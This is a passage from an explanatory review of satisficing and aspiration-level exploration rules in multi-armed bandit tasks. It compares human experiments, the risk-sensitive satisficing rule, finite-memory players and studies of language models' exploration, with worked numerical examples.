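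A known distribution of payoffs seems less likely to matter. Players in Hudja and Woods's experiment knew that an untried box would pay half the time on average, so they had a good reason to leave any box that paid less often. That gives a threshold of 0.5, so the information should have helped a threshold rule at least as much as a rule that compares boxes. Many players also seem to have made little use of it, because biased reinforcement learning, which doesn't work out expected payoffs from the known distribution, fit 91 people best, against 77 for the biased myopic strategy.

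The tally on the screen could matter more, since it let players compare the boxes without remembering anything. In Gans and colleagues' game, players had to click a button to see past results, and 44% never did. In Zid and colleagues' experiments, the threshold model's lead grew with the number of arms, while in Hudja and Woods' experiment the biased comparing strategies did as well with three boxes as with two. We would expect this difference if the tally removed most of the effort of tracking another box, but nobody in either experiment played both with and without it.

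The studies also compared different models, which may explain more than the difference in tasks. Hudja and Woods did not include a strategy that learns the value of the current box over several trials and compares it with a threshold. Their only rules that ignore the other boxes remember one payoff, count consecutive misses or ignore payoffs altogether. A threshold rule with a longer memory also predicts that people will switch less often after a miss as a problem goes on, because more of the later misses come from boxes with a good record. With the values used earlier to illustrate the threshold model (α = 0.4, β = 6 and ρ = 0.5), a player who misses on the first try of a new box leaves 77% of the time, and one who misses after five wins leaves 39% of the time. The falling switching rates therefore count against win-stay lose-shift, but not against satisficing with a longer memory.

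Zid and colleagues fitted a comparing model with a bonus for the last choice, which resembles the biased strategies, but their simple threshold model had a better AIC. Once both kinds of model included a habit that builds up gradually, they fitted about equally well. So in both kinds of task, comparing models improve a great deal when they include a habit, and the disagreement is about what else people do besides repeating choices.

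Hudja and Woods have published their data, so other researchers could fit the missing threshold rule to it. The three-box games would be the most useful, because they show which box people choose after leaving another. In the three-armed experiment of Zid and colleagues, the number of people who reliably moved to the better of the other two arms was barely above chance. If the three-box players with a tally in front of them usually moved to the better box, they were comparing the boxes, whatever made them leave.

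## What human exploration suggests for learners that do not maximize

Some researchers cite human behaviour as a reason to design artificial learners that do not maximize. They argue that people explore using aspiration levels, which takes little memory or calculation and earns nearly as much as the best strategy, so artificial learners could do the same. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) starts from the observation that animals and humans often do not maximize. Liu and Halpern (2020), in *Bounded Rationality in Las Vegas*, built a player on Simon's idea partly because it seemed closer to what people do.

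The experiments with people only partly support this argument. Zid and colleagues found that people in restless bandits decided whether to stay with an arm based mostly on its rewards. But a habit of repeating choices accounted for much of the threshold model's advantage, and where payoffs stayed fixed, strategies that compare the arms described most people best. Simulated learners can help test the rest of the argument, because researchers choose the rule and know exactly what the learner remembers.

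### A rule that weighs payoffs by experience

Tatsuji Takahashi's group at Tokyo Denki University has worked for years on a rule called risk-sensitive satisficing, or RS. The learner gives each arm the value

value = share of past choices × (average payoff − S)

where S is the aspiration level, and always picks the arm with the highest value.

Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, explain how this rule both explores and settles on an arm. While every arm has averaged less than S, all the values are negative. An arm with few tries has a small share, which keeps its value close to zero, so the learner tends to pick it. Once an arm has averaged more than S, its value is positive and rises with its share, so the learner prefers the satisfactory arm it has tried most.

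In a made-up example, S is 0.7. After 12 choices, the learner has earned a point on 6 of 10 tries of arm A and 1 of 2 tries of arm B.

| Choices so far | A's wins | B's wins | Value of A | Value of B | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 of 10 | 1 of 2 | −0.083 | −0.033 | B, which pays 0 |
| 13 | 6 of 10 | 1 of 3 | −0.077 | −0.085 | A, which pays 1 |
| 14 | 7 of 11 | 1 of 3 | −0.050 | −0.079 | A, which pays 1 |
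| 15 | 8 of 12 | 1 of 3 | −0.027 | −0.073 | A, which pays 1 |
| 16 | 9 of 13 | 1 of 3 | −0.006 | −0.069 | A, which pays 1 |
| 17 | 10 of 14 | 1 of 3 | 0.012 | −0.065 | A |

The learner first chooses B, although B has the worse record, because it has tried B only twice. After 17 choices A has averaged 71% and is satisfactory. Two misses in a row would still make the learner switch back to B, but if A's true reward rate is above 70%, its lead will grow until such switches stop. With an aspiration level of 0.4, the learner would have stayed with A from the start, even if both tries of B had been rewarded.

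Multiplying every value by the total number of choices doesn't change which arm ranks highest, and it turns the rule into a running tally. With S = 0.7, each win adds 0.3 to an arm's tally and each miss subtracts 0.7. Apart from the scale, this is the "Simple" model that Gans and colleagues fitted to people's choices. It was the best model for few of the players in their study and for none in Hudja and Woods's.

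Shinriki and colleagues have not fitted RS to behaviour, and they think a version with noisy choices, called Softsatisficing, would be better for this. But the earlier fits already allowed for noise, so for payoffs of 0 or 1 the evidence is against RS as a description of how most people play.

### When satisficing amounts to maximizing

A rule that describes people badly could still be a good design for a learner. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi proved that if at least one arm has a success rate above S, an RS learner will eventually choose only such arms.

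They also studied the learner's regret, the expected reward it loses by not always choosing the best arm. If a learner knows nothing about the payoffs in advance, its regret grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of choices. An RS learner's regret never exceeds a fixed amount if S lies midway between the success rates of the best and second-best arms. The researchers acknowledge that their proof uses some approximations, but their simulations agreed with it.

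Shinriki and colleagues explain why S has to lie between the success rates of the best and second-best arms. On average, each choice changes the chosen arm's tally by its success rate minus S. With S between the two rates, the best arm's tally tends to rise when the learner chooses it, while any other arm's tally tends to fall, so the learner cannot stay with a worse arm for long.

With such an aspiration level, only the best arm is good enough, so satisficing and maximizing are the same. The learner does better than an ordinary maximizer because it starts with a number that separates the best arm from the rest. A designer who does not know the payoffs has no obvious way to supply that number. If S is below both success rates, the learner may settle on the second-best arm, and the finite-regret result does not apply.

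### The aspiration level as a starting belief

Shinriki and colleagues rewrote RS as a way of estimating what each arm pays. Adding S to every value leaves the ranking of the arms unchanged and gives

estimate = (1 − share) × S + share × average payoff

This has the form of a Bayesian estimate, which combines evidence with a starting belief, in this case that every arm pays S. In ordinary Bayesian learning, the starting belief counts as a fixed number of observations. Here that number is how many times the learner has chosen the other arms, so it grows while the learner ignores an arm.

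The estimate for an abandoned arm therefore drifts back towards S, although the learner has forgotten none of its payoffs. The researchers call this pseudo-forgetting. In the example above, B has produced a reward once in three tries, and its estimate is 0.62 after 13 choices. If the learner then stays with A, B's estimate rises to 0.69 by the hundredth choice. It never reaches 0.7, so it cannot make the learner leave an arm that is good enough.

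Hertz and colleagues found a similar drift in people's choices. Their fits suggested that the target of the drift differs from the standard for a good payoff, whereas RS uses one number for both.

Shinriki and colleagues propose testing the idea by changing only the aspiration level, for instance by making animals hungrier. If RS is right, the animals' estimates of options they have abandoned should move towards the new level. In two rival models with explicit forgetting, those estimates instead return to a default unrelated to aspirations. The researchers' simulations could not distinguish the models because they set all the defaults to 0.6. RS also predicts that estimates drift only while the animal is choosing other options, so a pause in the task should have no effect.

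### A target that no arm can reach

If S is higher than any arm's success rate, an RS learner never settles on one arm. It chooses each arm in inverse proportion to how far that arm's success rate falls below S. Suppose two arms succeed 80% and 60% of the time. If S is 0.9, the shortfalls are 0.1 and 0.3, so the learner chooses the better arm three-quarters of the time and earns about 75 points per 100 trials. That is more than the 70 it would earn by splitting its choices evenly, but about 5 fewer than it would earn by always choosing the better arm, and this loss continues however long it plays.

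If S is 1, a win adds nothing to the tally and a miss subtracts one point, so the learner picks the arm with the fewest misses. With two arms, this is almost the same as win-stay lose-shift, and it earns the same 73 points.

Shinriki and colleagues simulated this case with eight arms, drawing their success rates at random between 0 and 100%, and averaged 1,000 runs. With S fixed at 1.0, regret grew in a straight line. They then added a procedure that lowers S as evidence comes in. At every step, it calculates how strong the evidence is against each of the other arms being better than the arm with the best record. The weaker that evidence, the higher S stays.

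For example, suppose the best arm has paid 80% of the time, the other arm has paid 60%, and S starts at 1. If these rates hold, the procedure lowers S to 0.91 after 10 tries of the other arm, 0.81 after 30, and 0.801 after 50. In the simulations, the learner that adjusted its level had much less regret than the one with a fixed level. It also did better than SAT-UCB+, another satisficing algorithm, which explores with uncertainty bonuses until some arm meets the aspiration level.

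Simon's satisficer lowers its standard until an option meets it, then stops looking. The adjusted RS learner keeps its standard slightly above the best record so far, so no arm ever qualifies and it goes on weighing the evidence about which arm is best. When its original target is out of reach, it behaves like a maximizer. That helps if the designer wants reward, but it would defeat the purpose if the designer chose a satisficer to avoid maximizing. The finite-regret result does not cover the adjusted rule, and Shinriki and colleagues tested it only on arms with fixed success rates.

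### Rewards measured against an aspiration level

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked why people keep comparing what they have with what they want. They simulated learners whose internal reward was the payoff minus an aspiration level, and searched for the aspiration level that produced the highest total payoff.

In one simulation, learners made 5,000 choices among ten arms. The best arm gave 1 point on average and the others gave between −1 and 0.9, all with a standard deviation of 1. Always choosing the best arm would have earned about 5,000 points.

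| Learner | Average total |
|---|---|
| Plain, learning from the payoffs themselves | 4,384 |
| Fixed aspiration level of 3.5 | 4,649 |
| Aspiration level rising from 2 to 3.5 | 4,796 |
| UCB | 4,876 |

The aspiration levels are far above the rewards the arms usually give. Even the best arm gives more than 3.5 points on less than 1% of pulls, so almost every reward falls short. Each arm the learner tries gets a negative value while untried arms stay at zero, so it keeps exploring until it has tried them all.

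The plain learner had no such push and explored by choosing at random on 10% of trials throughout. Those random choices alone would lose it about 470 points, most of its shortfall from 5,000. The learners with aspiration levels did best when they made no random choices.

In a bandit, a learner using the delta rule would behave the same way if, instead of comparing payoffs with a fixed aspiration level, it kept the real payoffs and started with an estimate of 3.5 points for every arm. The aspiration level therefore helps here by making the learner start out optimistic. However, Dubey and colleagues found that optimistic starting values could not fully replace comparison with an aspiration level in a simulated grid where learners had to find their way to food.

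Results in other environments were mixed. When all ten arms paid nearly the same, aspiration levels made no difference (4,786 and 4,791 points, against 4,792 for the plain learner). When the arms swapped payoffs halfway through, a fixed level helped, with 4,561 points against 4,191. When the payoffs drifted constantly, a learner with a fixed level earned less than the plain learner (30,880 against 32,220), but one whose level kept rising earned 34,609. These last totals varied widely from run to run. In the grid, when food was scarce, a level that suited the early search later caused the learner to learn needlessly long routes. Lowering the level by 10% halfway through fixed the problem.

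An aspiration level can improve exploration, but the best level and the best way to change it depended on the environment, and the researchers found them by trying many settings in that environment. A designer who could not run such a search would not know whether to raise or lower the level. UCB earned the most in the basic task without an aspiration level.

These learners also do the opposite of Simon's satisficer, which stops searching once it is satisfied. They find good arms because they are almost never satisfied and so keep searching.

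### How much memory a satisficer saves

One of the main reasons to use aspiration levels is to save effort, and Liu and Halpern measured that saving in memory. Their player has a fixed number of memory states, so it cannot keep an exact record of every arm. It tests one arm at a time against a "virtual arm" whose success rate is the aspiration level.

The player keeps a counter that starts at 0. Suppose the aspiration level is 0.7. If the real arm wins, the counter goes up by 1 with probability 0.3, the chance that the virtual arm would have missed. If the real arm misses, the counter goes down by 1 with probability 0.7. On average, the counter moves by the arm's success rate minus the aspiration level, just as a tally does in RS. At +20 the player accepts the arm and plays it permanently. At −3 it rejects the arm and tests the next one. If it rejects every arm, it lowers the aspiration level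 by a hundredth and starts again.

The player rejects arms quickly but accepts them slowly, because a wrong rejection does little harm and a wrong acceptance is permanent. At a level of 0.7, an arm that gives a reward 80% of the time has about an 80% chance of passing, while one that gives a reward 60% of the time has about a 1 in 10,000 chance. To avoid spending too long at levels that are far too high, the player first searches roughly, lowering the level by a tenth at a time.

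Liu and Halpern simulated bandits with 50 arms. After 50,000 choices, the arm the player chose had a success rate 0.008 below the best arm's on average. The gap was 0.025 for a learner that sometimes chose at random and 0.003 for Thompson sampling. Both of these methods need unlimited memory to keep exact records.

They also proved that a player with a fixed number of memory states cannot be optimal in general. It either eventually commits to one arm, which a run of luck may have made look better than it is, or always keeps some chance of playing a worse arm. Its average loss per choice therefore doesn't shrink to zero, although more memory can make it arbitrarily small.

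Satisficing needs much less memory than Thompson sampling, but so does an elimination tournament that Liu and Halpern also tested. The tournament has no aspiration level. It compares two arms, keeps the winner and tests it against the next arm. It used about 100,000 memory states, against 115,000 for the satisficing player, and did slightly better, with a gap of 0.007. Most of the saving comes from considering only one or two arms at a time. The aspiration level helps mainly when switching takes time or effort, because the tournament alternates between arms at every step. Liu and Halpern give the example of a gambler who would have to keep walking across a large room between two slot machines.

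Liu and Halpern also list ways in which their player resembles people, such as starting out optimistic, giving more weight to bad results and sticking with a "lucky" arm. They did not fit the player to human choices, however. The player never leaves an arm once it has accepted it, while people in Hudja and Woods's longest two-box games still switched after about 11% of misses.

### Stopping early and aiming lower

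All of these learners aim for as much reward as possible, and their designers judge them by how much they get. Shinriki and colleagues considered a measure designed for satisficers, which counts only shortfalls below the aspiration level, but used ordinary regret so that they could compare RS with Thompson sampling. Ordinary regret is a reasonable measure if satisficing is a search procedure, but it does not help a designer who wants a learner whose goal is only to reach the aspiration level.

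The experiments that found people using thresholds paid or told them to earn as much as they could. People used the thresholds to earn more with less effort. The results therefore give someone designing a learner some reason to try thresholds as a search method, but almost no information about how people behave when they want only a certain amount.

A learner can stop searching early without being limited in what it pursues. Liu and Halpern's player may stop testing arms after a few thousand choices and then collect reward from its chosen arm forever. If its designer added a much better arm and restarted the search from a high aspiration level, the player would probably find that arm and switch to it. Giving the player less time to search would make it worse at finding reward, but its goal would be no smaller.

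A learner with a limited goal may also search a great deal. An RS learner whose target is out of reach never stops exploring. Shinriki and colleagues also point to studies in which foraging animals tend to prefer variable food sources when their expected intake falls short of what they need, and reliable ones when it does not. A learner that has not yet met a modest goal might take more risks than a maximizer.

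RS also prefers some satisfactory arms to others. If the learner has tried two such arms equally often, it picks the one with the higher average. A learner with a truly limited goal would be indifferent between them, and would stay with its current arm even if told that the other paid more. None of these studies tested whether learners would stay after being told this.

### Language models and people on the same tasks

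Language models sometimes stop exploring early, although nobody designed them to be satisficers. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) compared people, language models and bandit algorithms on standard bandit tasks. Models that reasoned before answering behaved more like people, with a mix of directed and random exploration. When the payoffs changed over time, the language models adapted less well than people, but their regret was similar in some cases.

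In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) separated gathering information from using it. One of four buttons lit up red 90% of the time and the others 50% of the time. Players had between 2 and 15 presses to find out which button was different, and only their final answer counted. On some rounds, one or more buttons were unavailable.

The 46 people who finished all 100 games were right about 61% of the time, compared with 67.8% for an ideal player, and the best models did about as well as people. Several models that used extended reasoning drew conclusions from their evidence as well as people or better. But every model chose its presses less well than people, and the difference was significant in all but one condition. Extended reasoning reduced the models' losses from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points and their losses from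 poorly chosen presses by only 3.0.

The number of presses was fixed, so a model could not fail by stopping too soon. The best way to sample was to keep pressing the button most likely to be the odd one out. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 chose its presses almost regardless of earlier results, so its problem was focusing too little rather than committing too early.

Pan and Xie (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, had people and models play a game, not a bandit task, in which they combined elements to discover new ones. Most models did worse than people, but OpenAI's o1 did not. The researchers attributed the worse results to decisions made too early in the models' processing.

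*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that language models beat people on the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players choose repeatedly among four decks of cards, two of which pay better in the long run. Models and people both came to prefer the better decks, but the learning parameters that fitted the models differed from those that fitted people. The task is among the best known in psychology, so the models may have learned about it from their training text.

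Studies without human players show the early commitment more clearly. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), a model delegated work in each of 50 rounds to one of two other agents, one of which was better. Across 30 runs, models tended to choose one agent within a few rounds and stay with it, and in many runs they chose the worse one. UCB tried both and then settled on the better one. *Failing to Explore* (2026) found that models often searched around the first good solution they came across and earned less than simple programs that explored before exploiting.

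These models were trying to maximize and did it badly, so stopping early was a mistake rather than a sign of a modest goal. A similar pattern in people might suggest a low aspiration level, but in both people and models it could also come from habit. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), models playing a two-armed bandit chose so consistently that their fitted softmax parameter reached the limit the researchers had set. The researchers suggest adding a tendency to repeat choices to the formula, to test whether the models are really that rigid or the formula is leaving something out.
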